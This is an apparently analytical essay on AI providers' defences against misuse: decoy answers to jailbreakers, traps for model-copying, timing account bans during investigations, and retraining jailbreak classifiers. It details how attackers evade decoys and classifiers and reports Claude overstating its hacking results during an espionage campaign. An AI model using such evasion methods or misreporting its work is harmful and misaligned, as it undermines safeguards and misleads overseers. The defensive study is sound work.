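The first four graders could barely tell decoys from harmful answers, and two of them flagged decoys more often. The reasoning model did much better, but it still marked more than a third of the decoys as usable.

Six AI safety researchers from outside the project also rated the answers' usability from 0 to 4. Harmful answers averaged 3.38 and decoys 1.50. When the automated attacker broke the Qwen model's defences, decoy training lowered the average rating from 2.43 to 1.71 with the simpler defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with the other. The share of refusals with the other defence also rose from 25% to 57%, which explains part of the drop. Even these ratings are uncertain, because a safety researcher may not know whether a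 chemical procedure works.

Pushing the model too hard towards decoys can make it comply more often. In one experiment with a different kind of attack, HarmBench classified 58.1% of attacks as successful without the preference term and 66.4% with a strong one. The usable share of those successes fell from 58.1% to 43.2%, so the share of all attacks that produced something usable still fell, from about 34% to 29%. A weak preference term lowered that share further, to about 25%.

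The automated attacker could adapt to the defended model, but its reward came from a grader that decoys usually fool. In a harder test, the attack optimised directly for usable instructions, and decoy training didn't consistently help. That attack requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Still, the result suggests that the defence works best against attackers who don't check whether the answers they get are useful.

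The provider learns nothing new about the attacker from this training, but the training could make permissive monitoring safer by reducing the harm from answers that the provider misses or chooses to release.

### Wasting a copier's questions

Some attackers try to copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to fill those answers with facts that are true but useless to the copy.

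The researchers first had a language model list obsolete or marginal topics in a field, such as the old medical theory of the four humours. They dropped any topic that noticeably improved a test model's results, and linked the remaining 1,500 so that each led to three others. During a session, the system scores each question on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how long the questioning has gone on. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of these useless topics to each answer. A copying program that follows up unfamiliar names will ask about that topic, find others in the answer, and continue by asking about those.

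Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the target, trained copies based on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on questions from medicine, finance and law. After 500 questions, the copies agreed with GPT-4.1 on an average of 37.8% of test questions with the defence and 44% without it. In medicine, the gap grew to 11.3 percentage points at 1,000 questions, then narrowed to 8.1 at 2,000 as the program used up the useless topics.

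Of the four decoy papers, this is the only one with results for attackers who know about the defence and try to get around it. In medicine, with 500 questions, the defence still reduced agreement in every case:

| What the attacker does | Reduction in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid the trap | 8.2 |
| Strictly discards answers that seem irrelevant | 15.8 |
| Looks for the repeated wording of the added sentences | 7.0 |
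| Has a model screen topics for usefulness | 6.2 |
| Disguises the questions | 5.6 |
| Splits the questions over 5 sessions | 3.9 |
| Splits the questions over 20 sessions | 1.1 |

Discarding irrelevant answers backfired because the attacker also threw away many good ones. Splitting the work over 20 sessions nearly defeated the defence, and the remaining 1.1 points are within the variation between runs. Dai and Dong suggest tracking suspicion across a whole account, which would stop this unless the attacker also opened more accounts.

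The system flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.036%, or about 3,600 wrongly flagged questions a day for a provider that handles 10 million. The questions came from benchmarks, and real customers may behave differently.

### Honest users who get a decoy

In the earlier example, 3,500 of the 5,000 requests that a classifier flags each day are harmless. If the provider answered every flagged request with a decoy, the people who sent the harmless ones would get useless or false replies. People who are refused know to look elsewhere, but a nurse who asked what dose of a drug is dangerous might believe the wrong number in a decoy.

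Waiting for more evidence reduces these mistakes but doesn't prevent them. In an example from Li and colleagues, HoneyTrap's estimate of malicious intent rises from 9% to 34% to 55% over three messages as an attacker steers the conversation towards a false story about a president's drug use. The third message asks whether people should learn from past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, which a history student could easily ask too.

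HoneyTrap's tests on harmless conversations don't establish how often this would happen. The defended models scored well, but the conversations covered ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. Honest questions about poisons, explosives or hacking would be a much harder test.

A provider can avoid some of this harm by keeping false statements out of its decoys. The Active Honeypot Guardrail mainly uses vague answers and follow-up questions, which may waste an honest user's time but shouldn't give them wrong facts. Dai and Dong use accurate facts, but the sentence that introduces them can mislead. In one of their templates, an obsolete idea "offers a complementary perspective on the underlying principles". In an answer to a medical question, that wording could make a discredited theory sound useful.

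The provider could also reserve false answers for accounts that a person has reviewed and confirmed as abusive, so that few honest users would get one. But the provider could ban those accounts instead, so a decoy is worth using only if it helps an investigation, as a police undercover operation might.

Even rare decoys can damage trust. Once people know that a provider sometimes gives false answers on purpose, they have reason to doubt its true ones, especially on medicine and security, where the classifiers are most active. Consumer law may also restrict a company from selling answers it knows are false. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 caused a similar problem, though they involved no false information.

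### Attackers who check their answers

A skilled attacker can test a decoy answer by running the code, asking another company's model, or repeating the question from a second account. How long the decoy fools them depends on the subject. Fake malware fails within minutes, while a false laboratory procedure might waste weeks of their time. But biological and chemical weapons are among the subjects where checking is slowest, and they are also where any true information in a decoy is most dangerous.

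A decoy doesn't always have to fool an attacker for long. Stoll needed the intruder to keep reading for about an hour. An AI provider that only wants to see the attacker's next question needs the decoy to work for one turn. If the attacker discovers the decoy after that, it may become a liability, because the attacker then knows that the provider is watching and can invent a false purpose to mislead it.

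Simko and colleagues argue that decoys make large automated attacks harder, because the attacker needs a better grader or a person to sort through the results. This is true, but the better grader in their experiment is an open model that anyone can download. If half of an attacker's answers were decoys, about 68% of the answers that grader marked as usable would be genuine. The decoys would slow the attacker down, but he would still find many of the real answers.

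### True details in a false answer

The easiest way to write a convincing false procedure is to take a real one and change a few steps, but the rest stays correct, so an expert might be able to repair it. Simko and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they made four increasingly convincing sets of decoys. Graders rated the more convincing decoys as more usable. Very silly decoys, however, were so unlike real harmful answers that they seemed less effective for training.

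Decoy answers can also cause harm, because someone who follows false instructions for an explosive may injure themselves or their neighbours even if the device doesn't work as intended. For dangerous chemistry and biology, providers should therefore avoid fake procedures and use bait questions and general statements instead.

For less dangerous subjects, experts could write and check decoys in advance, much as Dai and Dong built their topics before the defence started. This is safer than having a model invent decoys during a conversation, but attackers may learn to recognise a fixed set. Dai and Dong used 20 wordings for their added sentences to make them harder to recognise.

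### Sending the request to a weaker model openly

A provider can respond to blocked requests without deception. Since June 2026, for example, Anthropic has passed blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model and notified the user. A biologist who gets a poor answer therefore knows why and can look elsewhere. An attacker also sees the notice and can change his approach at once, as he could after a refusal.

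The provider may still learn more by routing a request to a weaker model than by refusing it, because the user may reveal more of his purpose as he tries to improve on the weaker model's answer. But honest users and attackers both know they are dealing with a weaker model, so many may end the conversation.

Routing attacks to a weaker model limits harm well if the danger comes from abilities that only the strongest model has, such as finding difficult software flaws. It works less well if the weaker model can also provide the dangerous information, so that model still needs safeguards. Criminals do find less capable models useful, as the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show.

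A provider could combine routing with the follow-up question, the most defensible part of the Active Honeypot Guardrail. Along with the notice, the weaker model could ask what the user is working on. An honest user could answer or ignore the question, while an attacker would have to reveal his purpose, stay silent or make up a story that investigators could compare with his later requests. Asking would probably expose fewer attackers than a convincing decoy, but a wrongly flagged customer would lose only a little time.

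## Leaving a detected attacker active during an investigation

Many attackers work in groups, so a provider that has detected one member may want to leave that account open while it looks for the others. Delaying enforcement makes sense only if it can reveal something that isn't already in the provider's logs.

Suppose an analyst discovers on a Monday that a group is using an account to write phishing emails to hospital staff. The account shares a payment card with three others. If the provider bans all four that afternoon, the emails from those accounts stop, but the group learns that the provider has found it and may move to accounts the analyst doesn't know about. If the provider waits until Friday, the analyst may see the group log in to those other accounts, upload its tools or name more hospitals, but the group will also have four more days to send phishing emails.

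### What each side learns from a ban

Attackers expect to lose accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese network that used ChatGPT to edit its internal work reports. The network planned to keep backup accounts on social media and to keep its accounts' activity separate so platforms wouldn't notice they were coordinated.

Services that resell access to AI models prepare similarly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the attackers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account run by such a service, a new one replaces it.

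A ban can also show the group how the provider found it. If a group has 40 accounts split evenly between two payment cards, and only the 20 on one card disappear, it can guess that the provider traced them through the card. Banning all 40 in the same hour gives the group much less evidence. Video game companies often ban cheaters in waves for this reason.

However, another company may alert the attackers even if the provider leaves their account open to keep its investigation secret. For example, the social media platform X appears to have independently suspended some accounts connected to a second Chinese network that OpenAI investigated.

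Waiting is most useful when the information doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month he returned and asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

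The status report named hashtags that the campaign had used, and OpenAI's investigators found them on several websites. Other reports from the same user described more than 100 tactics for harassing and silencing critics. If OpenAI had closed the account after the first refusal, it would have missed the status report on Takaichi. But the model can refuse a request without an investigator noticing the user, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI decided to watch him. The user also needed ChatGPT only for editing by then, so the case is a poor guide to attackers who need malware.

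A provider that can recognise an attacker's requests may find the attacker's reserve accounts faster by banning the main ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude by collecting its answers and reasoning. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

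In a similar case in May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and it banned all the associated accounts that month.

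The platform's operator returned within days of the ban. His later activity showed that he was rerouting biology questions to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, and that the virus research had gone beyond a proposal. Anthropic therefore kept learning about the group after the ban, but Claude also helped the group by writing much of the rerouting code and editing some of the research documents. Anthropic describes the return as evasion and says it is still banning related accounts as it detects them.

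Even a long wait before banning an attacker may not reveal what an investigator most wants to know, such as whom an influence campaign reached. Anthropic says it can watch people prepare such a campaign on Claude but can't see the campaign once it goes live. To find out who saw the material, it relies on public sources and other companies' data, which remain available after a ban.

### What companies disclose about timing

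Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the clearest published timeline. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent Claude Code to break into organisations. It attributes the group to the Chinese state. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

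Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. Known attackers may therefore have remained active after detection for much less than ten days. An account that Anthropic found on the eighth day, for example, could have been active until then because nobody had found it.

Anthropic doesn't say how soon it banned each account after identifying it, when it warned each organisation, or whether any intrusions happened after it first detected the group. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether faster bans would have prevented a breach. The case does show that a provider can keep mapping an operation while it closes accounts.

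The other well-known case involves MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own model. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model, and confirmed the timing by comparing the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

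Anthropic says that detecting the campaign early gave it "unprecedented visibility" into how such copying works, from collecting the data to launching the model. Anthropic gives no date for the detection, the bans or MiniMax's switch to the new model, so its account doesn't show whether it let MiniMax continue in order to watch. MiniMax may have switched before anyone noticed the campaign, in which case investigators would have found the switch later in the logs. Anthropic may also have been banning accounts throughout while the reseller replaced them.

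Most other cases have even fewer dates:

| Case | Detected | Accounts banned | Victims or partners told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Organisations notified during the investigation, with no individual dates |
| Copying by MiniMax | While the campaign was running, no date | No date | Other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, no date |
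| Research on the chikungunya virus | May 2026 | May 2026 | Other AI companies and authorities, after the investigation |
| Data theft by associates of the ShinyHunters group | No date | No date | Victims and authorities, no date |
| Surveillance software for customers in the Persian Gulf | At the pilot stage, no date | June 2026 | Partners, no date |
| Two Chinese influence networks in OpenAI's June 2026 report | No date | No date | Not mentioned |

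The periods that companies report don't necessarily show how long they watched an attacker before acting. Anthropic counted 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026 from a network of deceptive dating apps, and more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July from a copying campaign by DeepSeek. Analysts may have chosen these periods when they searched old logs.

A detailed account of an attack can also leave unclear when investigators learned of each event. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it followed this as it happened or reconstructed it afterwards. Case studies usually present events in the order the attacker acted, which can be very different from the order in which investigators discovered them.

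The date an attack started does not show when it was discovered. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The twelve weeks in between could include time before OpenAI noticed the activity, time spent investigating it and time spent writing the report. Similarly, Google (2026) announced that it had disabled accounts linked to malicious activity, but the announcement doesn't establish how long Google had known about them.

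No company in the table says that it let harmful use continue in order to learn from it. Anthropic comes closest when it explains how it deals with resellers. It tries to trace accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them, instead of "banning proxy accounts individually". Some accounts might stay open during this tracing, but Anthropic doesn't say that they do. It also says that once it is confident that requests belong to an illicit copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

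Companies could settle the question by publishing four dates for each case: the first harmful use, the detection, the bans and the warnings to victims. They could round the dates to the nearest week if exact ones would help attackers work out how they were caught.

### Police operations that let crime continue

Police have let detected crimes continue during investigations, and courts and official reviewers have been able to examine those decisions. In June 2017, Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, an online market that mostly sold drugs, after German police arrested its two administrators. The Dutch police ran the site for a month. During that month the FBI closed a larger market, AlphaBay, and AlphaBay's users went looking for a replacement. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported an eightfold rise in new members at Hansa.

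The Dutch police changed the site's software so that it recorded users' passwords and copied their messages before encrypting them. They collected buyers' delivery addresses and passed about 10,000 foreign ones to Europol. Tens of thousands of orders went through the market while the police were running it, although they banned sales of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts.

Dutch law normally requires police to seize dangerous goods they know about, and prosecutors can make an exception only for a compelling investigative reason. The rule followed a parliamentary inquiry in the 1990s into detectives who had let large drug shipments through in the hope of catching the organisers. Europol called the action against the two markets a massive blow to crime on the dark web, but its assessment wasn't independent because it had supported the operation.

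In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a hidden website where people shared images of child sexual abuse, and kept it running for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses, so the site's existing records couldn't identify them. The FBI got a warrant to send visitors' computers software that would report their real addresses. By May 2017 it had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad. Investigators had identified or rescued 55 American children and 296 children in other countries.

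While the FBI ran the site, users could still upload and download images, and nobody could get the downloaded copies back. Several judges ruled that the magistrate had no authority to approve searches of computers outside her district. Appeals courts mostly allowed the evidence anyway, because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. In 2019 a federal appeals court also rejected the argument that running the site was so outrageous that a defendant should go free. These rulings settled whether prosecutors could use the evidence but left open whether the arrests and rescues justified letting users share abuse images for two more weeks.

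The gun-tracing operation Fast and Furious went much worse. From autumn 2009, agents in Arizona from ATF, the US firearms bureau, investigated people buying guns for Mexican drug cartels. The agents held off arresting the buyers because they hoped to build a case against the leaders. By January 2011, when prosecutors charged 20 people, the suspects had bought more than 2,000 guns for about $1.5 million, and ATF had seized only about 100 of them.

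In December 2010 a US Border Patrol agent, Brian Terry, died in a gunfight in Arizona. At the scene, investigators found two rifles that one of the suspects had bought 11 months earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the operation in 2012 and concluded that ATF and federal prosecutors had failed to give enough weight to public safety in the United States and Mexico. He referred 14 officials for possible discipline. In March 2010 ATF's deputy director had asked for a plan to end the investigation, but it continued for another ten months.

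The three operations differed most in how much control investigators had while they waited. The Dutch police ran the whole market and could remove the most dangerous product or shut the market down at any time. ATF lost track of most guns soon after the buyers left the shop. An AI provider has as much control over its own service as the Dutch police had over the market, but once it delivers working malware it is in ATF's position, because it can't track the file or take it back.

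The FBI also had a stronger reason to wait than most providers would, because it couldn't identify Playpen's visitors until they logged in again. A provider often has payment details, internet addresses and months of conversations before it opens an investigation. Attackers hide behind false identities and resellers, but Anthropic still traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers from information attached to their requests.

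### How to run a short delay

If a provider does decide to wait, it should take these steps:

1. Preserve the logs, including any that would normally expire during the investigation.
2. Look for linked accounts, and record how strong each link is.
3. Block the account's most dangerous requests immediately.
4. Warn anyone who is in danger, even if this might alert the attacker.
5. Set a deadline and name the person who can extend it.
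6. Ban all the linked accounts together.

The first step can make the others unnecessary. If the provider can already identify the attacker and his accounts from the logs, it should ban him straight away. It can still investigate after the ban. Anthropic, for example, continued to map the networks behind some Chinese surveillance operations after it had banned the accounts.

#### Linking accounts

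Analysts can link accounts through shared payment cards, internet addresses, unusual prompts or activity that starts and stops at the same time. The DeepSeek accounts in Anthropic's February 2026 report had identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. An investigation can also grow well beyond the first lead. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with its own website and an index ranking countries by "sovereignty".

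To decide when to stop looking, the provider can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds n₁ accounts, a second search finds n₂, and m accounts appear in both, the total is roughly:

total accounts = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if payment details reveal 60 accounts, matching prompts reveal 50, and 40 appear in both searches, the group has about 75 accounts. The analysts have found 70 of them, so about five are missing, and waiting another week would probably add little.

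This estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. If careless members reuse both their cards and their prompts, and careful members reuse neither, the two searches tend to find the same people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate therefore can't prove that the provider has found everyone, but the provider can use it to challenge an investigator who keeps asking for more time.

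Banning linked accounts can also catch innocent people. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group of Russian freelancers used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary work unrelated to weapons. Resellers' networks carry the traffic of many unrelated customers. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans whole networks involved in copying its models and has closed up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week. At that scale, a 1% error rate would mean hundreds of wrong bans a week. The provider should therefore require more than one kind of link before it bans an account, and offer an appeal.

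Some attackers use their victims' accounts. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed his requests with the real owners' traffic. ShinyHunters associates used another stolen key for about three weeks. In such cases the provider should cancel the key and tell its owner, who may be paying for the attack, rather than ban the owner's whole organisation.

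#### Restricting the account

A provider can leave an attacker's account open but restrict what he can do with it. If he is using an AI agent to break into networks, the provider can block every request that would run an attack tool and still let him ask for summaries or translations. It can also limit how many requests he sends. These restrictions resemble the ban on fentanyl at Hansa, and the honeynets that let intruders make only a few outgoing connections.

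An attacker may notice a restriction on one account and move to another account or another company, which ends the observation and may not reduce the harm. The Chinese company Zhipu made a similar move when Claude Fable's safeguards got in the way of its attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity abilities. It gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought those had weaker safeguards.

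Another way to restrict an account is to require proof of identity, which Anthropic already does when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. Many honest users can pass the check. An attacker who fails it loses the account, but he can't tell whether an analyst has linked it to his other accounts.

Restrictions are especially important when AI agents carry out the attack, because it can finish before investigators have discussed how to respond. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude could take one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a human operator spent only two to ten minutes on it. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompts to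 groups of autonomous agents. Waiting several days might be reasonable for a network that writes fake product reviews, but it would be far too long for an intrusion in progress.

#### Warning victims

The logs often contain the victims' names. In a romance scam that OpenAI stopped, the scammers used ChatGPT to write status reports listing each victim and the amount they hoped to take in a final payment, which they called the "kill". An investigator who reads these reports knows who is about to lose money. If the provider says nothing for a week to protect the investigation, some of those people may make the payment.

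Victims need a warning even if the provider bans the attacker immediately. In the espionage case, Anthropic found signs that the attackers had given other teams access to the victims' networks for longer-term spying. Closing the Claude accounts wouldn't have removed those teams.

The provider should check what it tells the targeted organisations, because the attacker's records may be wrong. Claude often overstated its results during the espionage campaign. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. A provider could start by telling all 30 organisations that someone had targeted them, and then confirm with each one whether the attackers got in. It should first reach them by telephone or through a trusted contact, since an intruder may be reading their email.

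The provider shouldn't delay a warning, even if it is likely to alert the attacker. It can ban the attacker's accounts when it sends the warning. The law may also require the provider to report some crimes before it finishes its investigation.

#### Setting the deadline

How long the provider waits before banning an attacker should depend on how quickly the attacker can hurt someone, since each extra day risks more harm. The provider might allow a few hours for an intrusion that it has already restricted, three days for a scam whose victims it has warned, and two weeks for a network of fake reviewers. In cases involving chemical or biological weapons or the sexual abuse of children, it should ban the account as soon as it has preserved the evidence, unless the police lawfully ask it to do something else.

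Someone outside the investigation should decide whether to extend the deadline, because investigators can nearly always name one more account they hope to find, as the ATF agents kept hoping to reach the cartel's leaders. To get an extension, the team should state in writing what it expects to learn, why it can't learn this from the logs, and what the attacker will be able to do in the meantime. The team should end the wait early if the attacker finds a new victim, gets around the restrictions, or appears to know that someone is watching.

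#### Banning the group together

When the provider decides to cut the group off, it should close, within minutes, every account it has firmly linked to the group, cancel any stolen keys and sign out active sessions. It should also make it harder for the group to return. After a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic often builds a detector for an attacker's habits, such as the fixed batches of 15 headlines that one propagandist in Bangladesh requested through 29 accounts.

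Other AI companies should hear about the group at the same time, because its members may already have accounts with them. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI told it about a banned user who kept returning to ChatGPT.

Even a well-timed ban may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had collected about 150,000 exchanges and Moonshot, another Chinese company, 3.4 million. By September it had attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek from two weeks of July, and 23 million to Moonshot from between May and July. Some of the increase may come from better detection. But if a group can replace its accounts this easily, the provider gains little by spending a few more days finding all of them, and would do better to fix the weakness the group was using.

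## Turning an observed attack into a fix

Learning about an attack protects people only if it shortens the time the attack works, from the attacker's first success until the provider deploys a fix. Each day the provider spends watching the attack adds to that time, so the extra examples it collects have to improve the fix enough to make up for the delay.

### The steps

1. Confirm that the technique works and find out what it unlocks.
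2. Generate variants of it.
3. Retrain the classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless requests.
4. Test the new classifier for missed attacks and new false positives.
5. Deploy it.
6. Search old logs for earlier uses of the technique.

To confirm a jailbreak, the provider can rerun it on an isolated copy of the model with several different harmful questions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, suggests grading a jailbreak by how many subjects it works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the content is, and how many people can get hold of it. The provider should also check whether the cause is a software bug. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks, and retraining a classifier won't fix those.

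The provider needs variants of the observed attack because a classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise only that prompt. A language model can generate these by applying the same technique to hundreds of other requests. Some of the requests should be harmless, or the classifier may learn to block everyone who writes in that style.

The log search shows who used the technique before and how long it went unnoticed. It may also turn up more examples without letting any attack continue. But running the new classifier over a month of logs could produce too many flags to read. At 10 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, it would flag 150,000 exchanges that month, so reviewers should start with those most similar to the known attack.

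### How many examples a fix needs

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed fixing jailbreaks quickly after seeing only a few of them. The researchers tested six techniques against three models, each guarded by a classifier. They used a language model to generate up to 1,000 variants from one example of each technique, then retrained the classifier on those variants. Successful attacks fell by an average of 99.6% for the same techniques and 93.6% for altered versions, with little increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

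When the researchers only repeated the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. They also had a language model write text patterns to filter out the attacks. With one example per technique, this cut successful attacks more than 15-fold, but it worked less well on altered versions of the attacks. A provider could use such a filter as a stopgap while it trains a classifier.

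Anthropic tested the approach on more data in May 2025. It took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier programme in which people attacked its classifiers, and split them in half by date. After it trained on variants of the earlier half, the attacks' success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

In this test, Anthropic needed only 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. The test doesn't show that a few examples are enough, because Anthropic had thousands. The later attacks also came from the same programme, so they probably resembled the earlier ones, and the attackers never had a chance to adapt to the retrained classifier.

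The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology would probably lower that rate.

Newer evidence comes from a product in daily use. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, and a group of AI agents does most of the remaining work:

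| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
| An agent checks them and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
| The system retrains the classifier | 6 hours |
| Extra training, needed for two of the six threats studied | 8 hours |

An update therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Between April and June the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language that its data-writing models handled poorly, so staff took over. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so these results provide little evidence about jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation.

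The harmless examples were as important as the attacks. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 67% of harmless ones. The updated classifier caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Observing more attacks wouldn't have fixed the false positives, because the classifier needed examples of harmless role-play.

Sangfor deploys an update automatically only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat. The score combines precision and recall. Losses are measured against the previous version, so small ones could add up over many updates, but they didn't over the six updates studied. Scores on five of six general safety tests rose slightly, and the sixth fell by 0.24 points.

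### When to stop watching

If one example is enough for a good fix, a provider that waits for ten lets at least nine more attacks succeed. Waiting is justified only if the extra examples prevent more than nine later attacks.

Peng and colleagues' averages suggest that, after a fix based on one example, roughly 0.4% of the attacks that used to succeed would still work, or 6.4% if attackers switched to altered versions. Even if letting nine more attacks succeed made the fix perfect, the improvement would prevent nine successful attacks only after about 2,250 further attempts of the same kind, or about 140 altered ones.

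The provider can also deploy a fix based on the first example and then collect more from the attempts it blocks, since it still sees those prompts. If its method needs 30 examples, as Sangfor's does, it can look for the rest in old logs and earlier blocked attempts, or have its own staff write them.

The provider can judge when it has enough examples by running the retrained classifier on each new one before adding it to the training data. If the classifier catches 30 in a row, the provider can be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than about 10% of attacks like these. More examples of the same kind would add little. A new example is still valuable if the classifier misses it, because attackers may have changed the technique.

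This applies to learning about the technique. A provider might keep an account open to find an attacker's associates, but it shouldn't describe that as research for a better classifier.

Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer can cause serious harm, since an attack may succeed before the provider knows what to fix. They note that it matters whether people try a jailbreak on mild requests before using it for something dangerous. If people do, the provider may learn the technique from a request for swear words and block it before anyone uses it to ask about weapons.

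### Detectors that learn without released answers

A provider may not need people to label the examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that retrains every week on its own labels. The data covers ten months of 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests.

The researchers labelled the first month of requests by hand. A detector trained on that month and never updated missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it missed 0.3%, the same as with retraining on correct labels for every request.

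The detector reads only the prompt, so a blocked request is as useful to it as an answered one. If the method works as well in practice, a provider gains nothing for this purpose by releasing answers.

The data is only partly realistic. The harmless requests came from real users, but the researchers created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by inserting harmful questions into templates, which they chose from 76 on a public website based on users' votes. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Real attackers who get blocked will change their prompts, probably faster than the website's votes changed in 2023.

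Self-training also needs enough hand-labelled data to start with. With only one week of it, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98% caught by a detector that never retrained. A self-trained detector also can't learn from attacks it misses. When Piet and colleagues tried two types of automated attack that weren't in the data, the detector caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. In a live system, the rest would have entered the next week's training data labelled as harmless.

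To catch unfamiliar attacks, a second tool tests what a prompt does. If a prompt produces a harmful answer, the tool separates the jailbreak from the question and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. It counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The tool caught 79% and 51% of the successful automated attacks, and the provider can run the whole test without delivering any of the answers. But it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which would mean 100,000 false flags a day for a provider that receives 10 million such requests. It is therefore better suited to suggesting cases for analysts than to retraining a classifier automatically.

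Several newer systems also look for attacks without waiting for one to succeed:

- *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that watches the model's internal activations across a stream of requests. It signals when the mix of attacks has changed, before the model returns an answer and without needing to know whether any attack worked.
- *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously on attacks that another program invents. The classifier caught an average of 95% of harmful content across nine safety tests.
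- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches new research papers for jailbreak techniques, as often as every week, and adds them to its store of known attacks.

An invented attack may not resemble what criminals do, and a criminal's private method won't appear in a research paper. A detector that looks for unusual prompts can miss harmful requests that look ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, AdaptiveGuard, and it never flagged two new kinds of misinformation because the wording was ordinary. Sangfor learns about gaps like these mainly from customers. One bank, for example, noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

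Providers can combine invented and observed attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for prompt injections that work against the company's web-browsing agent. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails that the agent reads. OpenAI says it found new strategies with this attacker before seeing them in real use, and it trained an updated agent to resist them. OpenAI can also feed attacks by real criminals into the same process.

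### Attackers who supply misleading examples

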